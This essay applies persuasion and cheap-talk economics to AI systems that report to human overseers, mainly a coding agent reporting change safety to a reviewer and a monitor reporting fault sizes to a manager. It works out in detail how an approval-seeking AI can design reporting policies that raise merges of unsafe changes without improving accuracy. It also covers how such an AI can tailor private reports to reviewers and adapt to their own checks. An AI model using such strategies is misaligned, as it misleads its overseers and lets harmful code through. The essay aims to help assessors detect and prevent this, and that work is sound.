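# Whether an AI's Commitment to a Reporting Policy Helps or Harms the People Who Read Its Reports

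## The reporting problem and its terms

A reporting policy is a rule that specifies what an AI system will tell the people who rely on it, for every fact it may learn. Such a policy is needed whenever an AI knows more than its reader, as when a coding agent describes its own changes to a reviewer or a monitoring system summarises logs for an auditor. A deployer or regulator can bind the AI in advance to a known policy, which they must also choose, or let the AI decide what to say once it has the facts.

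Economists have studied the same choice since the early 1980s, with people such as salesmen and prosecutors doing the reporting. They call the party who knows something and reports on it the sender, and the party who gets the report and makes a decision the receiver. Here the sender is an AI and the receiver is its reader. When the theory gives the sender a payoff, an AI's payoff stands for the outcomes that its training or instructions steer it towards. The argument does not depend on whether the AI has wishes.

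### A coding agent and its reviewer

Suppose an AI coding agent has changed a program and reports to a human reviewer whether the change is safe. The reviewer then merges or rejects the change. The state is the fact that only the agent knows, here whether the change is "safe" or "unsafe". From experience, the reviewer expects 30 percent of such changes to be safe, so her prior, the probability she gives to "safe" before any report, is 0.3. She scores 1 for a right decision (merging a safe change or rejecting an unsafe one) and 0 for a wrong one. These numbers match the opening example of *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), in which a prosecutor tries to convince a judge, both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge scores 1 for a just verdict.

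If the reviewer believes that a change is safe with probability p, merging earns her p on average and rejecting earns her 1 − p, so merging is better when p is above 1/2. At 1/2 the two are equally good, and the usual convention is that the reader does what the sender prefers, which here is merging. With no report, p stays at 0.3, so she rejects everything and is right 70 percent of the time. Her no-information payoff is therefore 0.7. Under full disclosure, a policy that lets her learn the state exactly, she is always right and earns 1.0.

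The assumption that the agent knows the state is weaker than it sounds. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest reading the state as the result of the most informative test the sender could run. Under this reading, an agent with imperfect tests discloses fully when it reports everything those tests show. Even with full disclosure, its reviewer will merge some bad changes, so her true score will be below 1.0.

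### Policies, posteriors and equilibrium

Formally, a reporting policy gives the probability of each possible report in each state. Take a lenient policy for the coding agent: it reports "safe" for every safe change and also for one unsafe change in seven, and "unsafe" for the rest. The reviewer, who knows this policy, wants her posterior, which is the probability she gives the state after the report. Bayes' rule supplies it:

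P(safe, given the report "safe") = (1 × 0.3) / (1 × 0.3 + 1/7 × 0.7) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75

Counting gives the same answer. Of 100 changes, 30 are safe and 70 are not. The agent reports "safe" for the 30 safe changes and for 10 of the unsafe ones, so 30 of its 40 "safe" reports are true. It correctly reports "unsafe" for the other 60. The reviewer merges the 40, rejects the 60, and is right 90 times out of 100.

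Her two posteriors, 0.75 and 0, average to the prior when weighted by how often they occur: 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.3. This holds for every policy, so no policy can raise a Bayesian reader's confidence on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit Bayes' rule places on a sender, since any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior can be produced by some policy. A policy can still change how confidence is spread over the cases, and because the reviewer's decision flips at 1/2, that spread matters to an agent that cares about the decision.

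The calculation took the policy as given. If nobody has fixed it, the reader has to work out what the AI's incentives lead it to report, while the AI's best report depends on how the reader will react. Economists analyze this circular problem by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own. When reports are free to send and the AI isn't bound to a policy, one equilibrium, called babbling, always exists (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*). In it, the reports carry no information and the reader ignores them. The AI gains nothing by making reports informative if she ignores them, and she gains nothing by using reports that carry no information.

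### What binds the AI, and when

The literature has three standard regimes, which differ in what keeps the sender truthful and when.

In cheap talk, nothing commits the sender to a reporting policy. Reports are free to make, the reader cannot check them, and the sender chooses them after learning the true state. Crawford and Sobel (1982) introduced the model in *Strategic Information Transmission*. They found that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's will typically report only a rough range in which the truth lies, and that the ranges become finer as their interests move closer. For informative reports to be an equilibrium, the sender must not be able to do better in any state by sending a different report. Most of what AI systems write to people has the form of cheap talk. Babichenko and colleagues describe negotiation in the board game Diplomacy, which researchers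 have taught language-model agents to play, as cheap-talk-style communication.

Verifiable disclosure also lets the sender choose after learning the state, but rules out false claims. Two 1981 papers started this line of work. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman may report or conceal each piece of data about his product but cannot misreport any, perhaps because a demonstration would expose him or because the law forbids it. In Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, the seller of a one-ounce diamond may say that it weighs at least half an ounce, or say nothing, but may not say that it weighs two ounces. In both papers, rational buyers take silence as bad news, so sellers end up disclosing everything, a process now called unravelling. The coding agent's equivalent is a log of tests that the reviewer can rerun, where the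 agent may leave out a failing test but cannot report it as a success.

Under commitment, the sender reports by a policy that somebody fixed and made known before the sender learned the state. An agent that has just found a flaw must follow that policy, even if it would now do better by reporting "safe". Bayesian persuasion, the theory Kamenica and Gentzkow founded, studies which policy a sender would choose if it could commit in this way. Commitment rules out babbling, because the announced policy fixes what each report means.

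Their paper also lists places where something close to commitment already exists. A school that grades coarsely has fixed in advance how much employers will learn about its students. Medical journals will consider a randomised trial only if its designers registered it before enrolling anyone. The example assumes for now that a deployer can hold an AI to its policy as firmly as a trial registry holds a drug company, but whether that is true is a separate question.

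The boundaries between these regimes are not sharp. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009), Navin Kartik models a sender who can lie but is penalised for claims that stray far from the truth. This model may fit an AI that was penalised for false statements in training better than either pure case does. Commitment and checking can also substitute for each other. Kamenica (2019) notes that full commitment leads to the same outcomes as letting the sender publicly choose how much to find out and then decide what to reveal through verifiable messages. If an agent announces its test suite beforehand and the reviewer can verify its logs, the agent may not also need to promise how it will word its reports.

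Commitment can also be partial. In a laboratory design that Frechette (2017) presents, a sender picks a policy that the receiver sees. The sender then learns the state and may secretly revise the policy. The credibility of the commitment is the probability that the message follows the original policy rather than the revision. The sender is fully bound when this probability is 1 and not bound at all when it is 0, in which case the game is cheap talk if the receiver also cannot verify messages.

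### What harm can mean

It would be natural to say that a policy harms readers when the AI's designers chose it to serve the AI's ends. By the reader's own score this is wrong. Suppose that the reviewer knows the policy, reasons by Bayes' rule and reads the report at no cost. Then the report cannot lower her expected payoff, whatever the motive behind it. She can always ignore it and collect 0.7, and she departs from that only when a posterior makes merging the better choice. In symbols, if report r arrives with probability P(r) and leaves her with the posterior p(r), then

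Σ P(r) × max[p(r), 1 − p(r)] ≥ max[0.3, 0.7] = 0.7

because choosing the best action separately for each report does at least as well as choosing one action for all of them.

This is an old point in decision theory. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent agent always prefers to collect free evidence, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

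Blackwell (1951) generalized this result in *Comparison of Experiments*. He called one source of evidence more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person with the first can achieve every expected result that the second allows. He then showed that this holds whenever adding noise to the output of the first could reproduce the second. Any reporting policy is full disclosure with noise added, and silence is any policy with enough noise added to remove all its information. So for every such reader, whatever she has at stake, full disclosure is at least as good as any other policy, and any policy is at least as good as silence.

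Policies between the two extremes often can't be ranked. Under a stricter policy than the lenient one, the agent reports "safe" for only 20 of the 30 safe changes and "unsafe" for the other 80 changes. Our reviewer is again right 90 times in 100. But a bank reviewer who merges only when she is at least 90 percent sure gets nothing from the lenient policy, because a change it reports as "safe" has only a 75 percent chance of being safe. The strict policy gives her 20 changes she can merge with certainty. A reviewer of throwaway prototypes who merges anything with at least a 10 percent chance of being safe gets nothing from the strict policy, because even the changes it reports as "unsafe" have a 12.5 percent chance (10 in 80) of being safe. He merges everything, as he would have without the reports. The lenient policy lets him discard 60 changes that are certainly bad. An assessor may therefore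 be unable to identify "the more informative policy" until she specifies the readers.

The guarantee holds only on average, and the reviewer under the lenient policy still merges 10 unsafe changes in every 100. It also applies only to a single reader whose being informed doesn't change how anyone else acts. Most importantly, she must be right about the policy. If she believes the agent follows the lenient policy when it in fact reports "safe" every time, she merges everything and scores 0.3, far below what she would have scored without reading any reports.

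Whether a commitment harms the reader depends on the alternative, so a claim of harm must state one. Three alternatives matter here: no report, the reports the AI would make without a commitment, and full disclosure. Suppose a binding policy is worth 0.8 to the reviewer, while no report is worth 0.7, uncommitted reports 0.9, and full disclosure 1. The policy leaves her 0.1 better off than no report, but 0.1 worse off than uncommitted reports and 0.2 worse off than full disclosure.

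Being able to commit to a reporting policy cannot leave the AI worse off. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender able to choose its policy gains at least as much from persuasion as it would in any other communication game, intuitively because it can always commit to what it would have said anyway. The reader has no such guarantee, and may be better or worse off than she would be with an AI that cannot commit.

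It is also the hardest to determine, since babbling is always an equilibrium and better equilibria may or may not exist. Babichenko and colleagues prove that deciding whether any equilibrium gives the receiver more than her no-information payoff is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large problems. When the receiver has only two actions, such as merge or reject, they give a fast algorithm, but it finds the equilibrium that is best for the sender. It is probably better to measure how a deployed system reports than to compute its equilibria.

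### The assessor's questions

Someone who must decide whether to give an AI reporter this kind of commitment can take the matter in the following order.

1. What does the AI gain from the reader's decision? An agent that is steered towards merging at any price will use a commitment differently from one that mostly shares the reviewer's aims.
2. Can the reader check what the AI reports? If false claims are impossible, silence may already give the AI away.
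3. Will the commitment hold? The reviewer who scored 0.3 above had trusted a policy that the agent was not following.
4. How do people in fact read reports? The floor of 0.7 belongs to a reader who applies Bayes' rule, and actual reviewers may not.
5. How does this particular model report when nothing binds it? Theory offers several equilibria, and the model will show one pattern of behaviour, perhaps none of them.
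6. What else could do the job? A second AI with opposed incentives might, or a change in what the first one gains.
7. If commitment still looks worth having, to which policy should the deployer bind the AI, and is there a good reason for it to be anything less than full disclosure?

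## When the AI only wants approval

Suppose the coding agent scores 1 if the reviewer merges a change and 0 if she rejects it, whether or not the change is safe. Training that rewarded only merges would push an agent towards this payoff. Economists call such preferences state-independent, and many human advisers have them. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, mention salespeople on commission, politicians who want to get elected and lawyers who want favourable rulings. The reviewer knows the agent's payoff and reads its reports with that in mind.

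### Without a commitment, the reports change nothing

Under cheap talk, the agent can't commit to a reporting policy. If the word "safe" made the reviewer more likely to merge than "unsafe", the agent would write "safe" about every change, and the word would carry no information. So in equilibrium, every report the agent actually sends must lead to a merge with the same probability. That probability can be above zero only if, after every report, the reviewer is at least 50 percent confident that the change is safe. But her posteriors must average to her prior of 0.3, so at least one report leaves her at 0.3 or lower, and she rejects after that one. She therefore rejects after all of them.

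The agent may still reveal some information in such an equilibrium, because it loses nothing by telling her things that don't change her decision. The outcome is the same as under babbling, because she merges nothing and is right 70 times in 100. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2025) gives the same answer for the prosecutor with a prior of 0.3, whom the judge ignores. The agent also does badly, since 30 of every 100 changes are safe but go unmerged whatever it writes.

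### The policy the agent would commit to

Now let the agent fix its policy in advance and choose that policy itself. It should certainly report "safe" for every safe change, since each one adds a merge and also makes the word more believable. The remaining choice is x, the probability of reporting "safe" when the change is unsafe. The reviewer merges on the report "safe" as long as

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x) ≥ 1/2,

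which holds for x up to 3/7. The agent goes right to that limit. Of 100 changes it reports "safe" for the 30 safe ones and for 30 of the 70 unsafe ones, and the reviewer merges all 60. No other policy gets more. At least half of whatever she merges must be safe, and there are only 30 safe changes to go round.

These are the numbers in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a prosecutor who wins convictions in 60 percent of cases before a judge who knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent. The reviewer's position is as odd as the judge's. She knows the policy and why the agent chose it, yet she is still right, or at least not wrong, to follow it.

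| Per 100 changes | Merged | Unsafe and merged | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report, or cheap talk | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The policy the agent prefers | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| The lenient policy (one unsafe change in seven reported "safe") | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| Full disclosure | 30 | 0 | 100 |

Merges rise from 0 to 0.6, but the reviewer's score stays at 0.7 because rejecting remains a best choice for her after every report. After "unsafe" she is certain that the change is bad. After "safe" she puts the probability that it is safe at exactly 1/2, where merging and rejecting earn the same. A reader gains from a report only if it sometimes makes her old default strictly worse than another choice, and this policy never does. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same result in sales. A firm that designs its product trials optimally sorts consumers into those who are sure the product is not for them and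 those who are only just willing to buy, and it keeps the whole surplus.

The reviewer makes 30 mistakes per 100 changes either way, but without reports she rejects 30 safe changes, and under the agent's policy she merges 30 unsafe ones. Both kinds of mistake count equally in her score, but they may not matter equally to the people who use the software. If a safe change benefits them by b and an unsafe one harms them by c, the policy is worth 30b − 30c to them per 100 changes, so it hurts them whenever c is greater than b. That seems the more likely case with security flaws.

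The agent does not need a lenient policy to gain from commitment. If it were bound to full disclosure, it would still get 30 merges, compared with none under cheap talk, and the reviewer would be right every time. The problem arises when the agent, or a developer who counts approvals, chooses the policy.

The agent's preferred policy depends on randomising, so two equally unsafe changes can get different reports. Kamenica and Lin prove that, outside exceptional cases, a sender gains from commitment if and only if its best committed policy randomises. The "only if" part holds because, when a policy doesn't randomise, each report typically leaves the reader with a clear favourite among her actions, so moving a few cases from one report to another wouldn't change how she responds to either. If in some state the sender preferred the action that another of its reports induces, it could gain by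 moving a few of those cases to that report. The best policy leaves no such gain, so the sender is already sending the report it likes best in every state and would do so without being bound.

In the example with two states, a ban on randomising leaves the agent with silence or full disclosure, and it picks full disclosure because that gets it 30 merges instead of none. But a ban on randomising alone would be easy to get round, because real changes differ in many ways unrelated to safety. A fixed rule could, for example, report "safe" for unsafe changes whose ticket numbers end in 1, 2 or 3. Kamenica and Lin use the example of a school, where a fair grading policy gives the same grade to students who are alike in every relevant way. The matching rule for a coding agent is that changes with the same safety-relevant features get the same report. Even this rule is less effective when some unsafe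 changes are much worse than others, because the agent can then set a threshold and report every change on the better side of it as "safe".

### Reading the answer off a graph

Kamenica and Gentzkow solve the general problem with a graph that has the reviewer's posterior on the horizontal axis and the agent's payoff at that posterior on the vertical axis. For this reviewer the graph is a step, with height 0 below 0.5 and height 1 from 0.5 upwards. A policy produces posteriors that average to the prior, 0.3, and its value to the agent is the average height of the graph at those posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs. With two posteriors, this average is the height at 0.3 of the straight line that joins the two points. The agent therefore wants the line between two points on the graph that is highest at 0.3. That line runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), and its height at 0.3 is 0.6.

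Repeating this for every prior traces out the concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph. Here the envelope is 2p for p up to 0.5 and 1 above that. The line also gives the policy. It runs from 0 to 0.5, and the prior of 0.3 lies six tenths of the way along, so the AI should report "safe" 60 percent of the time, and half of those reports should be false. The false reports cover 0.3 of all changes, and 0.7 of all changes are unsafe, so the AI reports 3/7 of the unsafe changes as safe, as before.

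A reviewer who expects 60 percent of changes to be safe merges every change even without a report. At that prior the envelope and the graph coincide, so the agent's best policy is to tell her nothing. Of every 100 changes she merges, 40 are unsafe. An approval-seeking agent therefore has less reason to report when its track record is good than when it is poor.

Lipnowski and Ravid found the corresponding picture for cheap talk. When the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, every report it sends must give it the same payoff, or it would always send the one with the highest payoff. So only flat lines are allowed. The sender's best payoff is then given by the quasiconcave envelope, the lowest curve on or above the graph that has no valleys, meaning that between any two points it never drops below the lower of them. The value of commitment to the sender is the gap between the two envelopes.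 In the code review, the step goes up and never comes down, so the quasiconcave envelope is the step itself. It is 0 at the prior, and the gap is 0.6.

Cheap talk does better when there is more than one thing to approve. In Lipnowski and Ravid's example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. Only one is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if he is at least three quarters sure that it is good. The think tank gets 2 if he passes the second reform, 1 if he passes the first and 0 if he passes neither. The graph now has a valley in the middle, because its height is 1 where he is confident in the first reform, 0 where he is unsure, and 2 where he is confident in the second. Filling the valley with a flat line gives 1 at the prior, which is the most the think tank can get from cheap talk. The concave envelope there is 5/3, which is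 the most it could get with commitment.

In the equilibrium where the think tank's payoff is 1, it recommends the second reform whenever that reform is good and a third of the time when it isn't. A recommendation for the second reform therefore leaves the lawmaker three quarters sure that it is good, and he passes it half the time. With commitment, the think tank can make the same recommendations, but he now passes the second reform every time it is recommended. Suppose a good reform is worth 1 to him and a bad one is worth −3, which fits his threshold. Then his average payoff is 1/3 in both cases, compared with 0 without advice and 1 under full disclosure. He learns something from the think tank even without commitment, and he learns nothing more when it commits to the policy it prefers.

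By the same reasoning, a seller with several products is fairly candid. If the seller wants a sale but doesn't care which product the buyer takes, and the products look alike beforehand, its best cheap-talk strategy is to name the product that suits the buyer best, which also benefits the buyer. An approval-seeking AI may therefore be a decent guide to which of several options is best but useless for judging whether any of them is good enough, which is the only question in the code review.

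Lipnowski and Ravid also prove that, with finitely many states and actions, a sender of this kind either gets its ideal outcome from cheap talk or strictly gains from commitment, at almost every prior. A developer whose product depends on approvals will therefore nearly always want it to have commitment power, so the developer's desire for commitment is poor evidence that readers would benefit.

Most readers have a little information of their own, which affects cheap talk and commitment differently. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, 2023) studies an adviser much like the think tank, who can get a payoff of about 3.8 with commitment and 3 by cheap talk. The paper then gives the decision-maker another option, the adviser's least favorite, which he would take only if he were at least 80 percent sure of one of the states. Cheap talk can still yield 3, but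 only in an equilibrium where the adviser is exactly indifferent between its messages in both states. Any private information the decision-maker has, however faint, destroys that equilibrium, though one that yields 2 survives. Under commitment, faint private information barely reduces the adviser's payoff. A reviewer's own glance at the code can therefore be enough to destroy an informative cheap-talk equilibrium.

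The reviewer's own knowledge may not help her against the committed coding agent, because the agent can adjust to it. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that a judge who hears "guilty" would gain from even a small amount of further evidence, because the report leaves her indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Suppose the reviewer runs a check that catches one unsafe change in five and never raises a false alarm. If the agent doesn't adjust, the check catches 6 of the 30 unsafe changes reported as "safe", and she is right 76 times in 100 instead of 70. But an agent that knows about the check will adjust, and can report "safe" for 37.5 unsafe changes in every 100 changes. The check catches 7.5 of them, she merges the other 30 along with the 30 safe ones, and she is again right 70 times in 100. A check that can also raise false alarms may leave her better off, since the agent can no longer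 keep the probability that a change is safe at exactly 1/2 after every result.

### One reader and many facts

An AI that reports on a single change can take the whole gain. A summary usually covers many facts, which gives the reader some protection. Yachbes and Tardos (2026) measure how much in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*. In their model, the state is a string of n bits. The person guesses every bit and scores one point for each correct guess. The AI sees the whole string, commits to a reporting policy and scores one point for each bit the person guesses as 1, whether or not the guess is right. When n = 1, this is the code review, with 1 meaning "safe".

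Write p for the prior probability that a given bit is 1, and R0 for the person's expected score with no report, which is the sum over the bits of the larger of p and 1 − p. Yachbes and Tardos prove that under any policy that is optimal for the AI, the person's score is at most

(n + R0) / 2.

So the reports can close at most half the gap between her unaided score, R0, and a perfect one. Since she can always get half the bits right by guessing, R0 is at least n/2, and her score with the reports is at most 3/2 times R0.

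The proof compares the score the AI can guarantee itself with the highest total the AI and the person can reach together. On each bit, the person gets a point for a correct guess, and the AI gets a point if the guess is 1. Their total is at most 2 if the bit is 1 and exactly 1 if the bit is 0. Over the whole string, their combined score is therefore at most n + P, where P is the expected number of 1s. Each point the AI can guarantee itself lowers the person's maximum score by one.

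The other step is to find a policy that guarantees the AI a minimum score. After seeing the true string, the AI draws a second string at random from the prior and announces the pair without revealing which is which. The person now thinks the two equally likely. Wherever at least one of them has a 1, she gives that bit at least a 1/2 chance of being 1 and guesses 1, with ties going the AI's way. She therefore guesses 1 on a bit with prior p with probability 2p − p². Now let M be the sum of min(1, 2p) over the bits, which is the most the AI could get if it could work on each bit separately, just as 2 × 0.3 gave 60 percent merges in the code review. Algebra shows that the pair policy earns at least (M + P)/2. The AI's optimal policy earns no less, so the person's score is at most n + P − (M + P)/2. Because R0 equals n + P − M, this is (n + R0)/2.

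Her actual gain can be smaller than the bound, and it is always zero when the bits are independent. The AI can then run a policy like the 3/7 one on each bit separately, collect the full M and leave her with R0. With ten unrelated code changes, each with a prior of 0.3, the reviewer makes 7 right decisions on average with or without the reports, although the general bound would allow 8.5. Yachbes and Tardos extend this to nearly independent bits. If every string has at least 1 − η times the probability it would have under independence, she gains at most ηn, or half a correct guess for ten bits and η = 0.05.

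Dependence between the bits helps her because a report that raises one bit's probability of being 1 to 1/2 may lower another's. Yachbes and Tardos give an example with six bits. The string 010111 has probability 0.3, 001000 and 111000 have 0.2 each, and 100110, 100011 and 100101 have 0.1 each. Five of the bits are 1 half the time and the third is 1 with probability 0.4, so without the AI she gets 3.1 bits right on average. If the AI could influence each bit separately, it could get her to guess 1 on 5.8 bits on average, but the links between the bits limit it to 5. Under one optimal policy, she gains the 0.8 that the AI loses and scores 3.9, which is 39/31, or about 1.26, times her unaided score. One of the four reports in that policy makes 001000 and 010111 equally likely, so she guesses 1 on the last five bits and gets 3.5 of the six right on average.

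In this example, the AI does equally well by staying silent. Five bits have probability exactly 1/2 of being 1, so if ties are broken in the AI's favor, the person guesses five 1s without any report and scores 3.1. The figure 3.9 comes from picking, among the policies that are equally good for the AI, the one that is best for her. "Guarantee" overstates a result of this form, which limits how much a misaligned reporter can help and doesn't ensure she gets more than the 3.1 she already had.

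The true limit on the ratio is between 39/31 and 3/2, but Yachbes and Tardos leave its exact value open. They list other gaps in their model, which assumes that a single AI sees everything and that each correct guess is worth the same however many others the reader gets right. Unlike a security reviewer, their reader also treats the two kinds of error alike, so every bit has the same threshold of 1/2.

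### Readers who differ

Yachbes and Tardos observe that each bit in their model acts like a separate reader who makes a yes-or-no decision and hears the same announcement as everyone else. In *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* (2019), Xu calls this public persuasion, as opposed to private persuasion, where the sender can send each receiver a separate signal. The distinction matters to readers because those with low standards can benefit from sharing a report with those whose standards are high.

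The following original arithmetic applies Kamenica and Gentzkow's method to a version of the code review that the published papers don't work through. Suppose a share s of reviewers will merge only if they are at least 80 percent sure, perhaps because they consider a bad merge four times as bad as missing a good one, and the rest merge at 50 percent as before. The agent must use one policy for all of them and has two sensible options.

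- It can aim at 0.5. It then reports "safe" 60 percent of the time, and only the lenient reviewers merge, for an average of 0.6 × (1 − s).
- It can aim at 0.8. It then reports "safe" only 0.3/0.8 = 37.5 percent of the time, and everyone merges.

The second policy is better for the agent when s, the share of strict reviewers, exceeds 0.375. Of 100 changes, the agent then reports "safe" for the 30 safe ones and 7.5 unsafe ones. The lenient reviewers merge these 37.5 changes and are right 0.925 of the time, up from 0.7. Their unsafe merges fall from 30 to 7.5, which also benefits users. The strict reviewers gain nothing, even though their standards caused the improvement, because a "safe" report only just meets their threshold for merging. If s is below 0.375, the agent tries to persuade only the lenient reviewers, and neither group gains.

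A wider spread of standards can lead the agent to disclose everything. When reviewers' thresholds vary, the agent's payoff at posterior p is the share of reviewers whose threshold is p or lower. If higher thresholds are always more common than lower ones, this payoff curve is convex, and Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender with a convex payoff curve prefers full disclosure. For instance, if the share is p² and the prior is 0.3, the agent's merge rate is 9 percent if it stays silent and 30 percent if it discloses everything.

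These benefits to reviewers disappear if one AI can tailor its report to each of them. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that when a sender can write to each receiver separately, and each receiver cares only about her own decision, the problem splits into one problem per receiver. The AI gives lenient reviewers the 3/7 policy and strict reviewers the stricter one. Each reviewer then does only as well as she would with no information.

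To do so, it must actually know which reviewers are strict and which are lenient, because asking them won't work. A lenient reviewer who claimed to be strict would get the report that makes her right 92.5% of the time. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2017) proves, for a class of problems with two actions, that a sender can achieve nothing by conditioning its disclosure on what receivers report about themselves that it couldn't achieve with a single policy for everyone. A supplement to the paper shows that this result generally fails when the receiver has more than two actions. The result also doesn't protect reviewers whose merge history the agent can see, since the agent doesn't need to ask them.

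Private reports are even more dangerous when the agent needs only one approval out of several. Dughmi and Xu, in *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (2016), construct a case with n identical receivers in which the sender wins if at least one of them acts. The sender always wins with private messages, but wins at most 2/(n + 1) of the time with a public one. For example, an agent might report to three code reviewers on 100 changes, of which 30 are safe. It tells all three "safe" when a change is safe, and when it isn't, it tells one of them, picked at random, "safe" and the other two "unsafe". Each reviewer hears "safe" about 53 times, and 30 of those reports are true, so she approves whenever she hears it. Every change gets an approval, including all 70 unsafe ones. Yet each reviewer's own verdicts are right about 77 times in 100, more often than they would be without the agent.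 A reviewer who cared about what gets merged would have to notice that her approval changes the outcome only when the other two have heard "unsafe", which happens only when the change is unsafe.

### The sign in the merge record

An approval-seeking agent that chooses its own commitment can be recognized by approvals that rise while decisions stay only as accurate as they would be without its reports. In the code review, merges go from 0 to 60 in 100, but correct decisions stay at 70. An assessor who looks only at adoption will think the reports are helping. To measure accuracy, she has to find out later which changes were safe, for a sample of the rejected ones as well as the merged ones. The baseline is the larger of the share of safe changes and the share of unsafe ones, recalculated whenever that mix shifts. If a bad merge does more harm than rejecting a safe change, the score has to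 weight the errors accordingly.

A weak agent with poor tests can also leave accuracy flat, but it will sometimes report "unsafe" about a good change. Under the policy above, every "unsafe" report is correct, so an audit that sampled only the agent's warnings would find no errors. The "safe" reports are true exactly as often as the reviewer requires before she merges, which here is half the time. Splitting the figures by reviewer also helps, since "safe" reports that are true half the time for one colleague and four fifths of the time for another suggest that the agent is tailoring its reports. Where any one of several people can approve a change, the accuracy to measure is that of the merges, because the individual reviewers may all be doing better than before even if the merges are not.

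## When the AI partly shares the reader's aims

The approval-seeking agent preferred the same decision whatever the facts were. An AI whose preferred decision depends on the facts benefits somewhat from a well-informed reader, so its reports may be informative even without a commitment. Whether a commitment then helps the reader depends on how their aims differ. The two main examples here have opposite results. In one, the AI always prefers a little more of something than the reader does. In the other, it earns extra from one particular decision.

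### An AI that always prefers a little more

Suppose a monitoring system reports a fault to a manager, who decides how much of the next working day her team will spend on it. The right amount of time, the state ω, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 day. If she allots a, she loses (a − ω)². The system's training penalized missed faults heavily, so its loss is (a − ω − b)², which is smallest when she allots ω + b. Here b is 0.12, about an hour of an eight-hour day. This is the standard version of the cheap-talk model that Crawford and Sobel introduced.

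With squared losses, the manager's best allotment after any report is the average of ω given that report. If she took the system's figures at face value, the system would do best by adding 0.12 to each. If she learned to subtract 0.12, it would do best by adding 0.24. The system therefore cannot report exact figures in equilibrium.

Coarse reports can. Suppose the system says only "small", when ω is below some cut-off t, or "large". The manager allots t/2 after "small" and (1 + t)/2 after "large". For neither word to be worth misusing, a system facing a fault exactly at the cut-off must find the two allotments equally good, which means that its ideal, t + b, lies halfway between them:

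t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], so t = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.12 the cut-off is 0.26, and the manager allots 0.13 of a day to faults reported as "small" and 0.63 to the rest. If a fault needs 0.2, the system would like 0.32 for it. It says "small" because 0.13 is closer to 0.32 than 0.63 is. The large gap between the two allotments keeps the system honest, because exaggerating would get it much more time than it wants.

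With more intervals, the same condition applies at every boundary and makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) sets out this recursion for a benchmark that puts language models in the system's place. Since the lengths must add up to 1, N intervals fit only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. At b = 0.12 that quantity is 0.48 for two intervals and 1.44 for three, so two is the maximum. Crawford and Sobel proved for a much wider class of preferences that equilibrium reports take this interval form. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the published proof that such equilibria exist, so the theorem stands.

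When the manager knows only that ω lies in an interval of length l, her expected loss is l²/12, and this happens with probability l. Her overall loss is therefore

(0.26³ + 0.74³) / 12 ≈ 0.035,

compared with 1/12, or 0.083, if she gets no report. In hours, her typical error (the square root of the loss) falls from about 2.3 to 1.5.

Babbling is still an equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel show that, before the state is known, both sides do best in the equilibrium with the most intervals. Once the AI knows the state, however, it may prefer babbling. If the fault needs 0.38, the AI's ideal is 0.5, which is what the manager would allot without a report, whereas reporting "large" gets it 0.63.

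### What the same AI would commit to

Now let the system choose a policy and be bound to it. Each allotment is the average of ω given a report, so under any policy her allotments average out to the average of ω, and her error a − ω averages to zero. Expanding the system's loss gives

average of (a − ω − b)² = average of (a − ω)² − 2b × average of (a − ω) + b² = the manager's loss + b².

The system therefore can't raise the manager's average allotment by any choice of policy. Its bias adds b² to its loss under every policy, and the rest of its loss equals hers. So they agree on which reporting policy is best, even though they disagree about how much time each fault should get. The system commits to full disclosure, which reduces the manager's loss from 0.035 to 0 and its own from 0.050 to 0.0144.

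The system cannot reach that outcome without the commitment. If the manager believed exact figures, the system would gain by overstating each fault, so she would stop believing them. The table repeats the calculation for other values of b, using the equilibrium with the most intervals.

| Bias b | Intervals without commitment | Reader's loss without commitment | AI's loss without commitment | AI's loss with commitment |
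|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 0.0327 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 | 0.0144 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.1458 | 0.0625 |

The reader's loss with commitment is 0 in every row. Her gain from commitment is largest when b is 1/4 or more, because then only babbling is possible without it. But without commitment, even a small bias causes a large loss relative to its size. At b = 0.01, the disagreement itself lowers the AI's payoff by 0.0001, while the vagueness it causes lowers each side's payoff by 0.0033. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) reports a similar finding for a sender who wants both to inform and to persuade. Without commitment, even a small desire to persuade can greatly reduce accuracy and welfare.

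Commitment to full disclosure also means the manager doesn't need to know the bias b. Without that commitment, she needs b to work out that "small" means below 0.26.

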